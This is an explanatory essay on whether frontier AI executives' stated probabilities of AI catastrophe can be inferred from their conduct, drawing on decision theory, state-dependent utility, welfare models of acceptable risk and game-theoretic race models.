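# Inferring AI executives' real risk beliefs from their conduct

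## What AI leaders say about catastrophe, and why people check it against their conduct

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk. All four men have publicly warned that AI could end in disaster for humanity, and all four have continued to build it. Two of them have put the chance of disaster between one in ten and one in four.

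People in the field call such a number p(doom). A plainer name is catastrophe probability, meaning the stated chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. A carmaker who gave odds like these for his own product would have to withdraw it, so people may suspect that the leaders do not mean the figures they give. Asking them again would settle little, because it would only produce another statement. Their budgets, lobbying and private choices might be better evidence, because acting on a belief has consequences for the person who holds it.

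### The figures

People quote Amodei's number most often. On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, the chief executive of the news outlet Axios asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In June 2026, the Bloomberg interviewer Emily Chang told him that he had spoken of a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational collapse". According to a machine transcript by Cockatoo, a transcription service, he accepted the number and went straight on to explain where the risk comes from.

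Musk told a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the remark in its collection of company leaders' statements, which runs to November 2025. In the same collection, Hassabis compares AI with climate change and nuclear energy but gives no percentage. Altman avoids percentages too. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he thought AI probably would not kill everyone but did not entirely rule it out.

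| Leader | Stated figure | Date | Event, as worded | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 10–25% | June 2026 | "Civilizational collapse" (the interviewer's words) | None given | Cockatoo |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | 10–20% | 2024 | AI "goes bad" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
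| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Declined to give one | July 2026 | AI wiping out humanity | None given | TMZ |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | None in the collection | To November 2025 | AI could be "terribly destructive" | None given | Future of Life Institute |

No two rows describe the same event, which matters most for Amodei. His two numbers add up to 100, leaving no room for a middling future. Taken literally, "really, really badly" must be a rough category for everything that falls well short of the good outcome. It would include extinction, and might include a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague. In another remark collected by the Future of Life Institute, he described Anthropic's main worry as dangers to "the lives of millions of people". An event that killed millions would be among the worst in history but would leave nearly all of humanity alive.

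Journalists have given more specific meanings to the outcome Amodei left vague. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster", and Axios had framed its question as one about the destruction of humanity. People who quote a p(doom) also mean different things by it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so Amodei's 25 percent sets only an upper limit on the probability he gives to extinction, which could be 20 percent or 1 percent.

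The estimates are also imprecise. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. The gap between Musk's 20 percent and Amodei's 25 percent is therefore too small to rely on. But a leader who privately put the risk at 0.1 percent rather than 10 percent would have reason to run his company quite differently, and his conduct might show it.

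### September 2026

Specialists had discussed these estimates for years before most people heard of them. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that many of them choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post at length.

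If that is right, the public statements understate how worried AI leaders are, which is the opposite of what most critics suspect. But the only evidence given is one man's report about unnamed colleagues.

The replies from inside Anthropic did more damage than the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Unlike Amodei's 25 percent, Hubinger's figure is for a specific event and period. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios. His generalization covers the executives,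 but it is only secondhand evidence of what they believe.

By 10 September the post had passed 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Franzen (2026) was unmoved, arguing in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its survival, and that people misusing AI were the more likely danger.

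This attention doesn't make Coxon's claim more likely to be true. Lichtenberg refers to Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, regardless of the evidence. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

The two chief executives at the center of the affair responded within the week. Altman discussed the doomsday fears in an interview with Shontell (2026), *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. He then named two ways AI progress "could go very badly", according to *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026). Amodei said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* and published the first of his essays on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress.

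By then many people had concluded that Hubinger's candor was a blunder, or that it was marketing timed for the weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes both reactions and compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Chang had made a similar comparison to Amodei in June, saying that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. Amodei agreed and said that "25% is too high", according to The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*.

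### Words, choices and what they cost

Economists have terms for this kind of problem, and a simple example can explain them. A man tells his neighbors there is a one-in-four chance that his brakes will fail, then drives to work the next morning.

His warning is cheap talk, a statement that is about as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Cheap talk can be sincere, but the neighbors would have heard the same words from a man who was making it up.

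Revealed preference is the method of inferring what someone wants from what he chooses, in this case to drive. Inferring what he believes takes added assumptions. If the man values his life and could have taken the bus, his driving suggests that he does not believe his own number. But he may fully believe it and still drive, perhaps because there is no bus and he will lose his job if he stays at home, or because he loves driving and thinks the risk is worth it.

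Now suppose that he leaves the car in the garage and spends an extra hour a day on the bus. That is a costly signal, an act that is less of a sacrifice for a sincere person than for an insincere one. The bus is equally slow for both, but the sincere man gives up only a drive he dreaded, while the man who invented the story gives up the use of a perfectly good car. Neighbors who see him at the bus stop therefore have evidence of his sincerity that his warning alone could not provide.

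Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Someone talking up the danger to raise Anthropic's valuation would have done better to wait. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so a critic who thinks fear raises the price of all AI companies could question his motives. His resignation is still good evidence that he means what he says, but it is much weaker evidence about Amodei or Altman, who have not left.

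Official documents can also reveal little about what executives believe. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares listed the end of humanity among its risk factors, Fortune reported. Companies have a legal motive to list any danger that investors might later sue over, so the filing would probably include this one whether Anthropic's leaders put the chance at 20 percent or at a small fraction of one percent.

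### Three readings of the same behavior

The man with the car could be driving for any of three reasons, and each has a counterpart among the AI companies.

On the first reading, the leaders do not believe the figures they give. The argument is that talking about catastrophe does the leaders no harm and helps their companies by making the product sound powerful, raising the company's value, and inviting regulation that would favor the firms already on top. Axios attributes roughly this view to critics of Anthropic and OpenAI. When Chang raised the charge that Amodei's warnings about jobs were "doom marketing", Amodei replied that the idea was "itself cheap marketing".

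Some early warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, long before he had an AI company to promote. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). Altman also grew milder as OpenAI grew richer, which is odd if fear sells. The Future of Life Institute traces his language from "lights out for all of us" in 2023 to a future that is "impressive but manageable" in 2025. However, he might well have made the same change if he were fitting his words to his audience.

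A gentler version of the first reading doesn't assume dishonesty. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number this way may never have thought of acting on it as he would on a 10 percent chance that his house will burn down this year.

The second reading is that the leaders believe their figures and that their rivals leave them little choice. Amodei told Chang that the probability comes from the technology together with the existence of many countries and many companies, with "new ones created if the void isn't filled" (Cockatoo). The airliner comparison doesn't fit this reading, because a passenger who distrusts a plane can stay on the ground, whereas Amodei thinks that everyone is already on board and that the only open question is who flies. According to a summary of *Inside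 the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended version of the same interview, he argues that Anthropic lowers the probability of collapse more than it raises it.

Some support for this reading comes from people with no wish to excuse the companies. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS NewsHour (transcript carried by TPT) that Coxon was blaming competition and the race with China more than Anthropic itself. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders, asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, according to Lichtenberg. People might do that if they wanted to slow down but felt unable to do it alone. However, the reading is convenient for leaders who want to build, who have a motive to overrate their rivals and may do so without noticing. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about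 OpenAI and China, and that it could help to justify pushing ahead.

On the third reading, the leaders believe their figures, have a real choice, and take the gamble because of what they value. Musk has come closest to saying so. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Axios quotes him. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman spoke of trade-offs he thinks people should accept for the sake of developing AI. Amodei talks about rivals, but he does not sound as if he would stop if he could. In the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he tells Chang that he does not believe in shutting the technology down and that he expects AI to bring a century's worth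 of scientific and medical progress.

So Amodei fits both the second reading and the third, and most of what he does each day would look the same under either. The two readings differ on what he would do if every rival agreed to stop. If only competition keeps a leader in the race, he would stop too, and he should want binding rules that make his rivals stop. A leader who has accepted the gamble would keep going, and would see little reason to want such rules unless they left his own company free to build.

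## Why the same act can fit very different beliefs

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and builds anyway isn't necessarily insincere or irrational. That depends on what he thinks there is to gain and lose, which people outside the company can't see.

### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose that someone has to decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Call the benefit of success G and the harm of a catastrophe L, both measured against not building, which counts as zero. If p is the chance of catastrophe, building brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. On average it is worth

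(1 − p)G − pL

which is above zero whenever

p < G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is a ceiling on the risk he will accept. If he thinks a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as success would be good (L = G), he builds at any risk below 50 percent. If he thinks it would be nine times as bad (L = 9G), he builds only below 10 percent. An observer who sees him build learns only that his p is below his ceiling, and doesn't know the ceiling. An executive with the 50 percent ceiling might privately believe the risk is 45 percent, while one with the 10 percent ceiling might believe it is 0.01 percent.

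The formula is more useful in reverse. If Amodei means his 25 percent and judges gambles by their average result, his decision to build implies that he regards the bad outcome as less than three times as bad as the good outcome is good. For a leader who says 10 percent, the limit is nine times. Many people would find even nine far too low for extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations. Someone who thought extinction was a thousand times as bad as success is good would have to stop building once the risk reached about 0.1 percent.

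The calculation also assumes that the world stays safe if he does not build. If rivals will build anyway, the world is at risk even if he doesn't, so the highest risk he could believe in and still choose to build goes up.

### Reading a belief from a bet

Economists have long hoped to infer more from people's choices than an upper limit on the probabilities they assign to events. Their standard method, which the statistician Leonard Savage put into its classic form in 1954, treats choices as bets. Suppose a man is indifferent between getting $100 if it rains tomorrow and getting $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The observer concludes that he thinks the chance of rain is one half.

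That only follows if $100 is worth as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one. If he has less use for money when it rains, he might think rain much more likely than not and still have no preference between the two bets. This difficulty is called state-dependent utility, because how much a person values something can depend on the state of the world.

The best-known example comes from a letter that the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage on 8 January 1971, about a man whose wife is gravely ill. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, reverses the roles and adds numbers. A woman's husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. For $10,000 she can buy an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed, and she can't decide whether to buy it. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indecision implies that she sees a 10 percent chance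 that he will stay paralyzed. But she loves him and would rather have the money if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indecision implies a 25 percent chance, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50 percent.

Observing more of her choices would not help. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, and only the product affects what she chooses. Anyone can therefore replace her probabilities with different ones, rescale the values to compensate, and predict the same behavior. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that if she gives every outcome some chance, her choices fit any set of nonzero probabilities. Tsakas reports that Savage told Aumann the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

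Extinction is about the worst case for inferring beliefs from conduct. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli imagines a husband who would be so devastated by his wife's death that nothing would matter to him afterwards. He believes her operation is as likely to fail as to succeed. Yet he would pay nothing for a bet that pays out if she dies, so he bets exactly like a man who is certain she will live.

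Human extinction would put everyone in that husband's position, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet. A bet that pays out only after extinction should therefore be worth nothing both to an executive who expects extinction and to one who thinks it impossible. For the same reason, an executive who keeps all his shares in his own company may still think extinction likely, since no other investment would serve him better if it came. Beliefs about lesser disasters are easier to infer from bets and investments, because survivors would still have a use for money, land and medicine. Amodei's "really, really badly" seems to include some disasters that most people would survive.

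Tsakas offers a way around the problem for ordinary cases. Suppose the paralyzed husband has taken part in a drug trial and nobody knows whether he got the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so her bets on which he got are undistorted. An observer can use those bets to work out what she believes about his recovery. But the method only works if winnings would be worth something to the bettor in every outcome, so it seems to fail for extinction too.

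Another approach is to watch people who can change the odds. According to Baccelli (2019), the economist Jacques Drèze and others hold that choices reveal beliefs only in such cases. Baccelli accepts that these cases reveal beliefs under some assumptions, but disputes that they are the only ones that do. AI leaders are in this position when they decide how much to spend on safety, but the amount also depends on what they think the money will buy. A leader who puts the risk at 25 percent but thinks safety research hardly works might spend as little as one who puts it at 0.1 percent. Baccelli reports that the decision theorist Robert Nau gave up on inferring beliefs from choices and concluded that an observer has to rely on what people say about their own probabilities, which for AI leaders brings back the problem of cheap talk.

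### People who choose badly

Everything so far assumes that people choose sensibly, given what they want and believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They modeled a person as a reward function, which describes what he wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all his skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to work out both the reward function and the planner.

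"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any set of wants fits any behavior, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. A man who builds AI might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he is doing, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite but get every decision backwards. He might also want nothing and act out of fixed habit. More evidence of his conduct cannot separate these accounts, because the proof holds even if an observer knows what he would do in every possible situation.

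Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and a realistic account of a person, with all their particular biases, is more complicated. They concluded that the observer has to add assumptions that observing behavior cannot supply.

This problem is less severe in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many of the necessary assumptions, and nobody seriously proposes that Altman runs OpenAI because he is trying to prevent AI and failing. But ordinary bad reasoning is possible. A leader could believe in a 25 percent risk, care about it a great deal, and keep building because he has never properly worked out what that belief and concern imply for his work. His conduct would look just like that of a leader who had weighed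 the risk and accepted it.

### Values that justify a large risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones calculates how high a thoughtful person's ceiling on acceptable risk could be, using a planner who wants the greatest total well-being for everyone. In his simpler model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but brings some risk of extinction in each year of use. The planner should continue as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

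At an annual risk of 1 percent, the ratio is 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), the planner should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. At 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5 and the planner should never start. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up", but a difference that no expert could measure can reverse the decision.

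In his second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. Risk aversion means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and a value near 1 is close to log utility.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
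|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one, because extra years do not lose their value in the same way. These cutoffs again come from the formula G / (G + L), where L is the whole value of the world without AI and G is the value AI adds to it.

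Amodei's 25 percent is far above the model's cutoffs of 4.9 and 1.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth, but just below the cutoffs of 29 and 26.5 percent if it also doubles the length of lives. If he believes his forecast of a century's worth of medical progress, then in this model he can consistently hold that figure and still build AI. A leader who expected AI only to make people richer would need to be unusually tolerant of risk to build at the same odds.

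Jones also points out that rich people should be much less willing to take this gamble for the sake of consumption, since they have so little to gain from consuming more. AI executives are very rich, so if selfish motives explain their willingness to accept a large risk, the hope of a longer life is a more likely explanation than the hope of more money, although the planner in Jones's model does not consider fame or power.

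Jones's cutoffs assume that the planner cannot wait for the risk to fall or pay to reduce it. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree and want lower cutoffs. Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. It falls toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but in one of Jones's examples where AI does, it rises above 90 percent because all the later generations live longer too.

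The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached an even higher figure by counting only people who are alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if

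(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

That number depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 33 percent. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their average lifespan would be no shorter than if they declined. When he accounts for this and for progress in safety research, the best course in his models is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

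Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would still quote the paper as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Someone who gave weight to future generations could reject the 97 percent figure completely. But a leader who cared mainly about himself, his family and other people now alive could sincerely believe that the risk of extinction is 25 percent and still think it reckless not to build superintelligence.

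### Whose belief, and how firmly he holds it

A company's actions may not reflect the beliefs of any one person in it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes OpenAI during Amodei's years there as divided between a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under the company's president, Greg Brockman, who usually won. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

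Anyone who inferred Amodei's beliefs from OpenAI's conduct in those years would have badly misjudged them. Observers could make the same mistake today about a chief executive who answers to a board, investors and customers. An act is better evidence of a leader's beliefs when he could have decided otherwise on his own authority than when a committee or regulator had the final say.

An executive may not have one settled belief about the risk. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks of a belief as a set of dispositions to say certain things, feel certain ways, be surprised by certain events, and act accordingly. Someone can have some of these dispositions without the rest, which Schwitzgebel calls in-between belief. An executive might sincerely tell an interviewer that the risk is 25 percent, feel real dread on some evenings, and approve next year's data centers without thinking about that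 number. It would be misleading to say simply that he does or doesn't believe in the danger. His budget would show that the belief doesn't guide his spending, but it wouldn't prove that he lied to the interviewer.

Self-interest can also shape a belief without making it insincere. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people look harder for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. An AI leader has many incentives to reason this way, and it could affect any part of the formula. He could lower his estimate of p, raise his estimate of the benefits, or play down how bad a catastrophe would be. A leader who has talked himself down to 1 percent will behave just like one who reached 1 percent by careful study, so we can't distinguish them by their conduct. Leaders who publicly say 10 or 25 percent do not seem to have lowered their estimate of p very much, but they may still have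 inflated the benefits or played down the harm.

### Warnings that sell

The charge that the warnings are marketing has several versions. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes the familiar case that they are a pitch to investors. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues instead that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich. According to Alexander, the most popular version is that the warnings are meant to win favorable regulation.

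Alexander thinks all of these are plainly false, and his best evidence comes from people who don't profit from warning about AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some insiders have warned at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Several leaders also gave their warnings before they had companies. And a company can raise money without stoking fear. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

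This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't address the more careful argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and the warnings sincere. He says the warnings still help sell the product, "intentional or not", because a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilization seems capable of routine work like answering a customer's email.

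Both men can be right. If independent experts commonly believe in a serious risk, a given AI leader is more likely to believe in it too, before anyone looks at what he says or does. But if a warning is good for business, he could give it whether or not he believed it, so hearing it from him shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

### How much an act should change an observer's mind

To judge whether a leader holds a stated belief, an observer can compare how likely each act would be if the leader held it and if the leader did not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the observer's odds before the act by this ratio gives the updated odds that the leader holds the belief.

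The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a leader says the risk is around 10 percent, and an observer thinks he is equally likely to believe that or to privately put it nearer 0.1 percent. The leader's company then publishes a safety plan. Perhaps 90 percent of leaders who believed the higher figure would do that, but so would 60 percent of the others, because customers and regulators like safety plans. Publication is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the leader believes the higher figure. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, and the observer should now be 60 percent confident that the leader believes what he says.

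Suppose instead that the leader holds back a finished model that would have earned billions. Perhaps 30 percent of believers might do that, compared with, say, 5 percent of the others. The ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.05, or 6, which raises the observer's estimate that the leader is a believer from 50 percent to about 86 percent. Holding back the model is much better evidence of belief than publishing the safety plan, even though most believers would not hold back the model and nearly all would publish the plan.

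A leader's inaction is also evidence, but here it is weak. If he releases the model on schedule, he does what 70 percent of believers and 95 percent of the others would have done. The ratio is about 0.74, so the observer's confidence that he is a believer falls only from 50 to 42 percent. A leader who makes no dramatic sacrifice has therefore not shown that he is insincere. The 70 percent includes believers who think the gamble is worth taking, whose boards overruled them, or who never quite connected their estimate of the risk with the decision.

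An observer should count the fact that these executives build AI only once, when setting the starting odds on what they believe. Everyone who runs a frontier lab builds AI, so this fact cannot help distinguish one executive's beliefs from another's.

The likelihood ratios for separate acts can be multiplied only if the acts are independent, given what the leader believes. With the invented figures, a published plan and a withheld model together give a ratio of 9, which raises the observer's probability to 90 percent. But if the leader published the plan and withheld the model because the same regulator was threatening him, the second act multiplies the ratio by much less than 6.

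## What competition does to the inference

The rule p < G / (G + L) leaves out rivals, though AI leaders nearly always mention them. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt development, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the outcome could be "a world that is less safe".

### If somebody else will build it

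Suppose that if he abstains, a rival builds with probability r, and that the rival's system has a chance q of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that he gains as much from the rival's success as from his own, and that if he builds, the rival doesn't. Abstaining is then worth

r[(1 − q)G − qL]

and building is better whenever

p < (1 − r) × G / (G + L) + r × q.

His ceiling is now an average of the old ceiling and the rival's risk, weighted by how likely the rival is to build. If G and L are 1, r is 0.9 and q is 0.3, abstaining is worth 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36 and building is worth 1 − 2p. He should therefore build if p is below 0.32, whereas without the rival his ceiling was 0.5. Competition makes this leader more cautious because he can leave building to the rival and will probably still get the benefits.

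For a leader who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the ceiling instead rises from 10 percent to 28 percent. These two leaders have very different values, yet they now disagree only when p is between 28 and 32 percent.

If the rival is certain to build, the rule becomes "build if p is below q". G, L and the absolute level of risk no longer matter. A leader who puts the risk from his own lab at 60 percent would still build if he put the risk from the rival's at 70. An observer who sees him build learns only that he thinks his lab is safer than the competition, which most people who run a lab probably think. A commenter on the forum post *When AI builds itself* makes this point about Anthropic, whose leaders need only suppose that they have better safety techniques than their competitors and care more about using them.

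Even that rule is too strict for a leader who wants to win himself. If a rival's success is worth nothing to him, G = L, and the rival is certain to build at 30 percent risk, he will build at any risk up to 65 percent.

### Replacing a rival or adding one

The calculation so far assumes full displacement, meaning that the leader's work replaces the rival's instead of adding to it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that others will build AI whatever he does. If that claim is true, his building doesn't stop them, and the world faces both risks. Full displacement requires rivals who would build if he abstained but won't if he goes ahead, perhaps because the first lab to reach superintelligence can block the rest, or because there is only enough money and talent for a few labs.

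Suppose an executive's system has a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, a rival's has a 30 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. If he displaces the rival, the total risk falls from 30 percent to 20. If both systems are built, it rises to 44 percent. To lower the risk on balance, he needs at least a 58 percent chance of displacing the rival. If his system's risk is 25 percent, he needs a 78 percent chance.

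His entry can also make rivals hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, r depends partly on his own choice. If staying out would cut the rival's chance of building from 90 percent to 50, the ceiling for the leader who fears catastrophe nine times as much falls from 28 percent to 20.

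There is no good measure of displacement among the real labs. According to the forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, Musk's xAI began in March 2023, before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. So Claude's release didn't provoke Musk to start xAI, and he started it even though Anthropic already existed.

As for r, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, and US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But none of these technologies had nearly as much money behind it as AI does. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling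 AI over five years. A leader today can reasonably think r is close to 1, but it is much less clear that he is justified in assuming displacement.

### How a race wears away safety

Rivals affect how carefully a leader builds as well as whether he builds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works and doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams.

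If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the teams settle on a disaster risk of

1 − μ / (en)

or zero when μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50 percent risk and five teams an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity brings these down to zero and 60 percent.

The risk is higher when all the teams can see each other's skill, because the leading team then sets its safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. In the two-team example, this raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. However, adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough, because only weak teams gamble and they become less likely to win.

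All of these teams cut safety even though they know the true risk and consider no outcome worse than a disaster. Weak precautions at a lab with a rival close behind are therefore poor evidence that its leader doubts the danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, describing a "suicide region" in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The simpler model gives a similar result at r = 1, where L disappears from the rule. This result depends on each player expecting the other to go ahead regardless. Under that assumption, conduct would reveal almost nothing about fear.

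### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Journalists usually call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to build if the other builds and to hold back if the other holds back.

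*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the same race can be either game, depending on the risk. The table applies its model to a leader who values winning at 1, losing to a rival at −1, and catastrophe at −9. If both labs build, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the labs do | His payoff at 5% risk | His payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
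| He builds, rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| He pauses, rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5 percent risk, he gains by building even if the rival has paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, it becomes an assurance game, because building while the rival is paused leaves him worse off. The switch comes at 10 percent, which is G / (G + L), the ceiling for a leader with no rivals, because a leader whose rivals have all paused is in the same position.

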